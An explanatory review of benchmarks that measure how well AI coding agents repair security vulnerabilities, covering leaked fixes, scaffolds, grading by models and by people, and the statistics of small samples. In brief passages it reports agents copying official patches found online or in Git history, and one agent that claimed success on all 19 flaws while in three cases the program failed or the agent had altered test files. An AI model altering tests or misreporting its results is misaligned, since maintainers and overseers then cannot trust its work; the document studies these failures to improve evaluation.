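which means that at most half of all the functions in the two sets appear in both. This excludes flaws that an agent could locate by reading the error report. It probably also widens the gap between the two scores, because a replayed PoC is most misleading when the crash is far from its cause. For an ordinary mix of C flaws, the factor may well be below 1.83.

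The factor could be different again for web code, because SQL injection produces no crash stack that could mislead the agent, and the sink is often the right place for the repair. In Liu and colleagues' study of missing permission checks, 2,094 patches stopped the attack and 1,925 of those also passed the functional tests, which gives a factor of 1.09. The same calculation gives 1.15 for the Go, JavaScript and Python patches that Wei and colleagues tested. But neither study compared outputs on a large set of legitimate inputs, so these factors are probably too low.

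### Remembered fixes

*SEC-Bench* (Lee et al., 2025) reported that the best agent then available patched 34.0% of the vulnerabilities in its benchmark. *PatchBench* tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark and reported a 97.3% pass rate. Models improved a great deal between the two tests, but memorised fixes may also have contributed to the higher score.

To estimate how often agents reproduce those fixes, the researchers devised a similarity score called DiffBLEU. It adapts CodeBLEU to patches:

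DiffBLEU = 0.3 · *B* + 0.3 · *B*_w + 0.2 · *A* + 0.2 · *D*

*B* measures how many of the short token sequences in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch. *B*_w does the same but gives more weight to programming-language keywords. *A* and *D* compare the code around the two patches, *A* by its grammatical structure and *D* by which values depend on which. Before the comparison, the software removes comments, replaces literal values with placeholders and marks each token as added or removed, so that adding a check does not look like deleting one.

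The researchers called a patch memorised if it scored above 0.75. They tested the threshold on 100 patches that three people had labelled by hand. Every patch above the threshold was substantially similar to the developers' fix, as were 1.1% of those below it.

| Model | Above 0.75 when working alone | Above 0.75 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
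| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| **Average** | **11%** | **25%** |

The human labels measured only how alike two patches are, so a high score doesn't show that the model remembered anything. In one example from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same boundary check as the developers in the same place, with a differently worded error message. Codex may have recalled the fix, but a competent programmer who had never seen it might write the same check.

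The increase from 11% to 25% is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that agents see more of the surrounding code, which may help a model recall the fix. But agents can also test their patches, and a model that repairs more flaws correctly will produce more patches that resemble correct ones. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* reports that SEC-bench leaves each project's full Git history (its record of past changes) in place, so an agent could also find the official fix there and copy it.

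*PatchBench* moved each flaw into a newer version of its program, renamed variables and restructured the nearby code so that the old patch would no longer work, even if an agent had memorised it. For the same three agents, the share of patches above 0.75 fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Some of that fall is unrelated to memorisation, because these flaws are harder to locate, and about 40% of the patches changed entirely different places from the reference patch. A better-controlled experiment would test agents on the same flaws before and after the restructuring.

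### What the prompt contains

The reliability study compared three Claude models on 112 bugs. It also included two controlled experiments, both using only Claude Sonnet 4, that changed the information the model received.

| Information added | Bugs | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build and test the program | 25 in C/C++ | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
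| How to build and test the program | 62 in Go | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| How to build and test the program | 25 in Rust | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| The PoC, as an unreadable input file | 25 in C/C++ | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |
| The PoC, as source code | 62 in Go | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |

Build instructions helped mainly with C and C++ projects, which each have their own build procedure. Most Go and Rust projects use the same few standard commands, which the model could already use without instructions. The increase of 20 percentage points represents five bugs, from one run under each condition, so its exact size is uncertain.

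The form of the proof of concept (PoC) mattered more than whether the agent had one. A Go PoC is a short program that shows which function to call and how. Most of the C and C++ PoCs are opaque files, and the agent already had an error report showing where the program crashed. With the Go PoC's source code in the prompt, 16 more patches stopped the PoC, but only four more passed the developer's test. The researchers also graded patches with that PoC, so an agent could tailor its patch to it.

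Studies of web code also differ in what they tell the model about the attack. SlicePatch's prompt includes the attack itself, while the models in Liu and colleagues' study were given only a written description of it.

### What the agent can look up

The researchers also ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found three ways for an agent to get the answer. In the first case, web search was on by default. The bug was in a Go package called xz, and the agent downloaded the official fix within its first four actions after reading the description.

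Another bug was in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous HTML to protect websites from cross-site scripting. The bug's description mentioned an earlier, related bug. The agent searched the project's Git history for it, found a fix that made the same kind of change, and followed it almost line by line. The researchers point out that a human developer would do the same. This is good practice in ordinary work, but it means the test can't show whether the model can devise the repair itself.

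The last leak came from a mistake in an early version of the test software, which let the agent read a folder containing the official patch. The agent's edits were identical to that patch. An agent that can run commands can still download files or read the history when the search tool is switched off, so a benchmark also has to block the network, delete the history and keep the answers on a separate system. Six of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that the researchers surveyed kept the full history.

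Errors in the set-up can also lower a score. Claude Code sends each command to a smaller model for a safety check before running it. The researchers' software did not recognise the name of that model, so every check took about two minutes to time out. On a large project that needs many commands, the agent could run out of time and appear unable to repair the flaw.

### Correct patches marked as failures

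ByteDance, which maintains *PATCHEVAL*, found that some of the benchmark's exploit tests, adapted from the projects' own regression tests, were tied too closely to one particular fix. In July 2026 it published revised tests for all 230 flaws as *PatchEval-Verified* (2026).

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 of the 230 flaws (83.9%) under the new tests, while the best system in the original study repaired 53. The two scores differ in the model, the agent and the tests, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the old tests lowered scores. Some revised tests are stricter than the originals, and ByteDance warns that an official patch may now fail them.

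*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti Pinheiro, 2026) presents a smaller, independent benchmark that measures the effect more clearly. This benchmark, called CVE-Bench, has 20 flaws from Python projects. Two other benchmarks, both from 2025, have the same name. The one by Wang and colleagues is unrelated and has 509 flaws, and the other tests how well agents attack web applications.

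Five models tried to fix each of the 20 flaws three times. They had the full security advisory in one attempt, only a description of what an attacker could do in another, and only the location of the code with a hint in a third. Hidden tests then checked whether the flaw was gone. Many official fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write the missing tests from the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one.

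A test can meet those two conditions and still reject a correct patch that differs from the official one, as five tests did. After Gatti Pinheiro corrected them on 28 May 2026 and recalculated the results, each model gained two to four successes in its 60 runs, which raised its score by 3 to 7 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, with GPT-5.5 first at 30 successful runs and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 nano second at 29.

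### How much the scaffold contributes

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs on 19 flaws in large Java projects. The flaws came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by the American defence research agency DARPA. The first design is a fixed workflow that always follows the same steps: find the suspicious code, ask for a patch, test it and try again. The second is a single agent that chooses its own steps but works through a set of specialised tools. The third uses separate agents to diagnose the flaw, plan the repair, write it and test it. The fourth is Claude Code, a general coding agent that can run any command.

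A patch had to stop the PoC and pass the project's functional tests.

| Design | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Team of agents | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 of 19 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate ranged from 42% to 84% depending on the scaffold. The team of agents was the best of the three specialised designs with GPT-5 and the worst with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test included only 19 flaws, so a difference of one or two repairs means little.

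Claude Code's advantage required roughly 100,000 to 370,000 tokens per repair, while the fixed workflow with GPT-5 never used more than about 30,000. Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws, but when Xu and colleagues ran the full tests themselves, they found that in three cases the patched program failed or the agent had altered the test files.

*PatchBench* shows a similar range. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 59.2% of the flaws when run in Codex but only 29.6% when run in RoboDuck, a system built for the AI Cyber Challenge. RoboDuck can end a run as soon as a patch fails to apply. Buttercup, another system from the contest, produced no patch for 23.5% of the tasks because it found no relevant code.

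The choice of model made about as much difference. In OpenHands, scores ranged from 31.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, good general-purpose scaffolds may be nearly interchangeable, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same in Codex and OpenHands. Raising the budget limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased Codex's score by only 2.3 percentage points.

### The uncertainty in a score from 46 flaws

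Even with perfect tests, a score is only an estimate of how often a system would repair similar flaws. In Liu and colleagues' study, Claude Code made three attempts at each of 46 flaws, and 109 of the 138 attempts succeeded (78.99%). For a success rate *p* in *n* independent trials, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

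Using 138 for *n* would be too optimistic, because attempts at the same flaw are not independent. An agent may repair an easy flaw every time and never repair a hard one. If all three attempts always had the same result, the repeats would add no information and *n* would be 46.

| Assumption about attempts at the same flaw | *n* | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 138 | 3.5 points | 72% to 86% |
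| Always the same result | 46 | 6.0 points | 67% to 91% |

The true uncertainty probably lies between the two estimates, since Claude Code's total did vary from run to run. Claude Opus 4.8 with the two simple scaffolds succeeded in 104 of 138 attempts (75.36%), 3.6 points below Claude Code. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 5.0 points here even under the optimistic assumption. The study therefore cannot show which system is better.

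Testing more flaws narrows the interval slowly, since halving its width takes four times as many flaws, or 184 instead of 46. Estimating a success rate of 79% to within 5 points, with one attempt per flaw, would take about 255 flaws.

When two systems attempt the same flaws, a paired test such as McNemar's is usually more sensitive. It ignores the cases where both succeed or both fail. In Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 16 runs where Laguna M.1, a model from the company Poolside, failed, and the reverse happened in five. McNemar's statistic is

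(|16 − 5| − 1)² / (16 + 5) = 4.76.

If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 2.9% of the time. Gatti Pinheiro gives 1.5%, which matches a one-sided test that counts only splits in favour of GPT-5.5. On the page, all four comparisons between OpenAI and Poolside models fall below the conventional 5% threshold, but a two-sided test gives 2.9%, 3.4%, 5.5% and 8.1%, so only two do. Even these figures may be too low, because the 60 runs per model cover only 20 flaws. Gatti Pinheiro estimates that telling apart models as close as the three from OpenAI would take about 700 tasks.

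These calculations also treat the flaws as a random sample. The many Memos flaws in Liu and colleagues' collection probably share much of their permission code, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than calculated. The intervals also don't account for faulty tests or leaked fixes.

### What a report has to state

The reliability study includes a checklist for researchers, and Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests similar questions for companies to ask a vendor. Together with the sample-size problem, they suggest that a report should state:

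- the exact model, the scaffold and its version, and the limits on time and money;
- how many flaws the researchers used, which applications they came from and how the researchers chose them;
- the full prompt, including any build instructions and the form of any PoC;
- whether the agent could reach the internet, the Git history or the official patch;
- which tests a patch had to pass, including whether they covered the developer's test, which Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that recent repair systems leave out;
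- whether anyone tried the tests on correct patches that differ from the official one;
- how the researchers counted timeouts, patches that did not apply and failures of the test software;
- how many attempts the system made at each flaw, and whether the score is an average or counts any success;
- the result for each flaw, so that others can calculate an interval or run a paired test.

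## Patches judged by models and by people

A wrong patch can pass every automatic check, as a few of Codex's did in *PatchBench*. Team Atlanta, which competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, reports a larger problem in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*. Even in the best configuration it tried, about 20% of the patches passed all automated checks but were wrong, and in other configurations the share reached 40%. The team read all 145 of these patches. The most common problem, found in 55 of them, was that the patch fixed the flaw but changed or broke the program's normal behaviour.

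To catch such patches, someone has to read them. Skilled reviewers are scarce, so researchers often give the job to a language model.

### How a model grades a patch

A model grader usually receives a description of the flaw, the original code and the patch, and often the maintainers' fix as well. After reading these, and sometimes other files, it chooses one of a fixed set of verdicts, such as "fixed" or "fixed, but changes something else".

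Suppose a patch to the clerk's customer search deletes apostrophes on the search page. A replayed attack now fails, so the exploit test passes. A grader that reads the code could notice that a nightly report calls the same unsafe function, or that the clerk still can't find a customer named O'Brien. This doesn't require writing a test for either problem in advance or running the application.

The drawback is that the grader predicts what the program will do without seeing it run. Wei and colleagues found that one of the model judges they tried had approved a patch that did not compile. A grader that uses the official patch as its standard can also inherit that patch's mistakes, and it has to guess whether a change in behaviour is damage or part of the repair. Models seem to do better on narrower tasks, such as labelling why a patch failed after tests have shown that it did.

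### 1Password's 6,080 patches

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026) relied on model graders throughout. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The researchers, who worked for 1Password, tested GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

They chose six serious flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, the coding agent Gemini CLI and Spring AI, a Java library for adding AI features to applications. None of these is a web application like an online shop, although developers can use Spring AI to build one.

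For each flaw, each model worked in three modes and with nine prompts. In one mode the agent could not build or run the program. The prompts differed in style, in how much they explained and in whether the explanation was correct. With 20 patches for each combination, the total was

2 models × 6 flaws × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 = 6,480 patches.

The researchers excluded 400 in which the agent appeared to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080.

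In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, and the study's other model graded it too. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two verdicts with equal weight because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
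| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, introduced a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

Even the top two rows include some fragile repairs. 1Password reports that more than a third of the patches in those rows blocked the way to a dangerous operation instead of removing the operation. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, while a proper repair would have replaced the evaluator with a restricted one.

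### How reliable the grades were

Human reviewers checked a sample of the grades, and the researchers published their code and data. The security consultancy Trail of Bits examined this material in *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* (September 2026) and found considerable disagreement.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model grading its own patch and human reviewer: was the original flaw fixed? | 87.7% |
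| Same pair: did the patch introduce new bugs? | 70.5% |
| Same pair: which of five detailed outcomes applies? | 65.9% |
| One model and the other: which of the five outcomes applies? | 63.2% |

The graders were much better at recognising a repaired flaw than at noticing new damage. This is unsurprising, because they had a description of the flaw, so they knew where to look for the repair but not where to look for new damage. Averaging two graders' scores helps if one is too strict and the other too lenient, but it doesn't correct a mistake that both make.

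The official fix for the Linux kernel flaw contained an off-by-one error, a count or boundary wrong by one, which was itself a vulnerability. The models repeated this error in 248 patches, and the automated grader caught it in only 24 of them. The grader also marked many Chrome patches as clean even though they still let the program use memory it had already released.

Errors in the other direction were also common. Agents had instructions not to change existing tests, but a correct fix sometimes requires updating one. Trail of Bits reports that the grader counted an intended change in behaviour as damage in 8% of the ActiveMQ verdicts.

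These errors don't clearly favour either side of the dispute. If the grader called all 224 of the missed Linux patches clean, correcting those verdicts would lower the overall clean-fix rate by 3.7 percentage points. ActiveMQ accounts for about a sixth of the patches, so correcting 8% of its verdicts would raise the rate by 1.4 points at most. Correcting the Chrome errors would lower it again. The mistakes that Trail of Bits lists are good reasons to distrust the grades, but together they suggest that the 26% rate may be too high.

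### The objections to the experiment

Trail of Bits objects more strongly to the conditions under which the agents worked. Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply a wrong fix, and these account for 22% of the data. Trials in which the agent could not run code account for 36%, with some overlap between the two groups. GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort. Those were the default settings, and neither was the highest available.

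Agents that had a PoC were also told to stop once their patch blocked it, but the graders then looked for other vulnerable paths. This is unfair as a test of what a model can do, though less unfair as a test of repair systems, which often stop once a known check passes. Agentic Autofix, for example, stops when CodeQL no longer raises the alert.

The misleading prompts turn out to matter less than one might expect. 1Password gives a clean-fix rate of 15% with incorrect information about the cause or the repair, and 31% with carefully checked, correct guidance. If the 15% describes the two prompts in question, the rate for the other seven is

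(26.0 − 0.22 × 15) / 0.78 = 29.1%.

Dropping the bad advice therefore raises the headline figure by only three points. 1Password's announcement does not give a separate rate for the trials without testing, so the same calculation is impossible for them.

The choice of flaws affects the results far more. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% on one flaw to 60% on another. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the average over six flaws at about nine percentage points. With so few flaws, the 95% interval for that average uses a multiplier of about 2.6 instead of the usual 1.96 and runs from roughly 3% to 49%. Thousands of patches per model cannot narrow the interval, because they all target the same six flaws. The interval applies only to similarly complex flaws, since the researchers deliberately left out easy ones.

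Press coverage did not always make that clear. CyberScoop wrote that generative AI is more likely to produce an exploitable patch or new bugs than to close a vulnerability, and mentioned the complexity of the six flaws only afterwards.

### Why 86% and 26% answer different questions

Trail of Bits also calculated its own figure from 1Password's data. It kept only the trials in which agents could run code, were not told to apply a wrong fix, and had not consulted the official patch. This left 3,067 of the 6,080 patches, of which 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

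| | 1Password's 26% | Trail of Bits' 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | 6,080 | 3,067 |
| Prompts that prescribe a wrong fix | Included | Excluded |
| Trials without running code | Included | Excluded |
| What a patch must do | Fix the flaw, preserve behaviour and add no new vulnerability | Stop one known attack |
| Evidence | Two models' grades | Recorded test results |

Most of the difference comes from what a patch has to do to count as a success. The study had about 1,581 clean fixes in all. Even if every one came from the 3,067 trials that Trail of Bits kept, the clean-fix rate would be 52%. The real rate is lower, because some of the excluded trials also produced clean fixes. If the grades are roughly right, at least a third of the patches in Trail of Bits' own selection stopped the attack but did not count as clean.

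On the C and C++ programs in *PatchBench*, scores based on the PoC alone were 1.83 times as high as full scores, and here they are at least 1.67 times as high. The gap is large in both studies, but they are hard to compare directly because one graded patches with tests and the other with models.

Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not prove the repair is complete. Its 86% figure is useful to a team under attack that needs to stop a particular exploit today. The 26% figure is closer to what a maintainer needs to know before merging a patch, but it covers only complex flaws and mixes good and bad conditions in proportions no real team would face.

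### Replies and interests

1Password has defended the set-up as a model of plausible constraints on developers, including default settings, cost limits and the chance of misunderstanding the flaw. It accepts that these constraints may have limited the agents, and says stronger verification should be studied next. It also released all 6,480 patches so others can check them.

The company updated the paper on 26 October, without Hoodlet's involvement. 山下 (2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* on the Japanese site ITmedia NEWS, reports that the paper's new title, unlike the original, limits the claim to complex and novel flaws.

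The stated hypothesis also changed, which is harder to explain. In the original paper, Mierczuk and colleagues write that they had expected models to fail, or to add new vulnerabilities, more than 30% of the time. The current announcement gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67%. The results confirm the original prediction and contradict the later one.

Both sides have a stake in the result. 1Password sells security software, and the study was the first project of its new research team, which a striking result would help publicise. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI, whose model was one of the two tested. Together they run Patch the Planet, a programme in which agents and engineers find and repair flaws in open-source projects. Mierczuk and colleagues criticised one of the programme's patches in their paper, and Trail of Bits concedes that the criticism was correct.

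*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) describes a closer connection, since all three people who wrote the study had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work. Hussain criticises the study for arithmetic errors, for claiming that very little earlier research existed, and for calling comments from three people in the industry "peer review". These criticisms don't change the 26% figure, but they are a reason to check the rest of the study carefully. Hussain also wants more independent testing of AI companies' claims, provided it is rigorous.

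### How often people get a fix wrong

Another objection is that there is no human score to compare with the 26%. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post by Davi Ottenheimer, points out that the study allows human fixes to be checked in only two programs, and that both fixes were defective. One was the Linux fix with the off-by-one error, and the other was in freenginx, a web server written in C.

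The freenginx flaw let Perl code destroy a callback (a function the server stores to run later) before the server used it. An agent working under a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that kept the callback alive, but the patch left one vulnerable path open and added a new crash. If a request timed out, the server made the request unusable and then released the callback. Releasing it could run Perl code that still needed the request. The maintainer rejected the patch and wrote another that closed all three vulnerable paths but caused the same crash.

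Two fixes are too small a sample, so Trail of Bits looked at its consulting records. Its engineers report flaws to clients and later check the clients' repairs. Of 2,265 first fixes from 2024 to 2026, 283 (12.5%) did not fully resolve the flaw, even though the developers knew their own software, had a detailed report and expected a review. Some clients corrected mistakes after an informal conversation, and those failures may be missing from the records.

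The 12.5% figure is not directly comparable with 1Password's 53.9%. The consulting records cover all kinds of flaws, while 1Password picked complex ones. A client's patch also counts as a success even if it disturbs unrelated behaviour. Trail of Bits says a direct comparison would need the same tasks and working conditions.

Its records from Patch the Planet cover patches that agents wrote under engineers' direction. By 14 September 2026, maintainers had decided on 186 proposed changes and merged 126 of them. They merged 91 with no observed revision to the security fix and 33 after one, and the other two cases are unclear. Only four of the 60 rejections were explicitly for technical reasons. In 36 others, a different version of the work replaced the submission.

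About a quarter of the merged changes thus needed their security fix corrected or extended, even though an engineer had already checked them. Trail of Bits then searched about 33,500 later commits for problems that its patches had caused. It found at least ten functional bugs, four bugs in build, test or release tools, and one that slowed a program down, but no exploitable vulnerability. Some functional bugs are hard to distinguish from vulnerabilities. For example, one patch to go-jose, an encryption library, stopped a crash but exposed a missing check, so the library accepted encrypted messages whose keys had the wrong length for the declared method.

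These bugs had got past both an engineer and a maintainer, but the number of bugs that reviewers caught is unknown, so the records don't give a detection rate.

### Repairing code with a model's help

Two studies from 2026 look more closely at how people work with models' patches. The first, a June pilot by Biolo and colleagues, looked for what they call fake fixes, patches that pass the functional tests but fail the security tests. Eight students each repaired four flawed Python programs, two with help from GPT-4o mini and two without. They had 20 minutes per program and could run a visible set of tests as often as they liked, but nobody told them the flaw's location or type. After each submission, the researchers also ran hidden tests with different attacks on the same flaw.

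| Result | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Passed functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed functional and security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

If the model's help made no difference, both fake fixes would fall on the same side about half the time by chance. The time saved is equally uncertain.

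The students' comments are perhaps more informative. They knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, so they trusted the model's output with little checking. Some noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass. If the model had given them a bad patch, they might well have submitted it, but the pilot did not measure whether they could tell good patches from bad ones.

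### Whether a patch's stated origin matters

The November study, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), tested people as reviewers. The researchers recruited Master's students from security courses at three universities and professionals from three companies. After removing people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, they had 93 valid responses, 79 from students and 14 from professionals.

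Each participant saw four real flaws in Java projects. One let a malicious archive write files outside its target folder, two could cause an endless loop, and one let a malicious document read private files. For each flaw, the participant compared two patches side by side, rated them and chose one.

Participants then read that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and chose again. In fact, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches. For half of the choices, the patch the participant had chosen was labeled as the human's, and for the other half as the model's. The table shows how often participants switched to the other patch.

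| Stated author of the chosen patch | Students | Professionals | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |
| A language model | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The label changed some people's judgement. Participants were nearly three times as likely to abandon a patch if they believed a model had written it. Still, most kept their choice either way, and more than 70% of the written explanations did not discuss the patch's origin.

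The effect came from the students. The professionals switched equally often in both cases, but with only 28 of their choices per row, the study could easily have missed a difference as large as the students'. The statistical test treats all 372 choices as independent, although each person made four, so the overall result is probably a little less certain than the reported *p*-value of 0.004 indicates.

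This experiment cannot show whether people recognise bad patches either, because it used only patches that fixed the flaw without altering the original behaviour. Iannone and colleagues had checked all eight in advance with exploit tests and by hand, so switching to the "human" patch did no harm. They also told the participants that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests.

One participant may have made the opposite mistake, rejecting a patch because it still seemed to have a vulnerability that an attacker could probably exploit. If the researchers' own check was right, this was a false alarm.

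Participants mentioned security in 45% of their explanations and ease of understanding in 36%. Professionals mentioned ease of understanding more often (43%) than security (27%), perhaps because they took the researchers' word that the patches worked. In the closing questions, 86% of all participants said that readability had influenced them strongly, and 82% said the same of added comments, but only 43% said so of the number of changed lines.

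Good comments help a reviewer check a correct patch. But a language model can also write clear comments for an incorrect patch, and none of the participants reviewed an incorrect one. An experiment that included both correct and incorrect patches, all explained equally clearly, would be much more useful to a team deciding how far to trust its reviewers.

### The cost of a review

Writing a patch has become cheap. 1Password paid an average of $2.11 per attempt with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, including the agent's own checks. At a clean-fix rate of 26%, that is about $9 per clean fix, not counting the cost of identifying which patches are clean.

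*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), quotes 1Password's paper, which predicts that reviewers will spend most of their time rejecting "an avalanche of unnecessary code". The paper also argues that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to approve a patch could usually have written a good one.

A simple calculation shows when this argument holds. Let *r* be the time needed to review a model's patch, *h* the time needed to write one by hand, and *p* the probability that the model's patch is good. If the reviewer writes a patch by hand whenever the model's is bad, the expected time is *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*. This is less than *h* only if

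*r* < *p* × *h*.

When *p* is 26%, the model saves time only if reviewing a patch takes less than about a quarter of the time needed to write one. If a review takes as long as writing the patch, as the paper suggests for complex flaws, the model never saves time. For a parameterised query in the clerk's search, a reviewer can see within a minute that the patch is right, and *p* is probably also high.

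The formula is somewhat biased against the models. It assumes that nobody reviews handwritten patches, although one in eight of the first fixes in Trail of Bits' records was incomplete. It also assumes that reviewers learn nothing from a bad patch, although reading one may help them write a good one faster. But it favors the models by assuming that reviewers never approve a bad patch.

Automatic checks can raise *p* by discarding bad patches before a person sees them. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to base verification on running the code rather than inspecting it, with experts as the final reviewers. Trail of Bits has released agent instructions that follow this approach. The agent must write a check that fails on the old code and passes on the new, try at least one other route to the same flaw, look for damage nearby, and treat a failed build as inconclusive. Trail of Bits had not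 used these instructions for the Patch the Planet work and gives no results for them.

Someone also has to review the vulnerability reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes maintainers sorting real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms. In its first week, the programme filed 51 issues and 64 proposed changes across 19 projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers examine the findings first to avoid adding to the maintainers' workload. This moves part of the work to paid staff, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to merge each change.

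In Anthropic's November tally, about 4,460 reported flaws still had no known patch. At 1Password's average price and clean-fix rate, models could produce one clean fix for each flaw for about $42,000, but people would have to read some 17,000 patches. The real number of patches would be smaller, because most of those flaws are probably easier to repair than the six 1Password chose, and some of the reports may be false alarms. Reviewers' time would still be the main expense.

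Wheeler weighs the evidence similarly. The guide cites both the 26% and the criticism of it, and Wheeler considers 86% far too generous a measure of repair. Wheeler also notes that 67 of the 213 tasks in *PatchBench* were not solved by any system, and advises developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. Models are especially good at repairs to one line or a few adjacent lines, once told what to fix, and weakest when a repair is complex or depends on local context. A maintainer with a long list of reports could therefore let agents draft the small, local repairs and save careful review for flaws that involve several files or an unwritten rule about who may see what.
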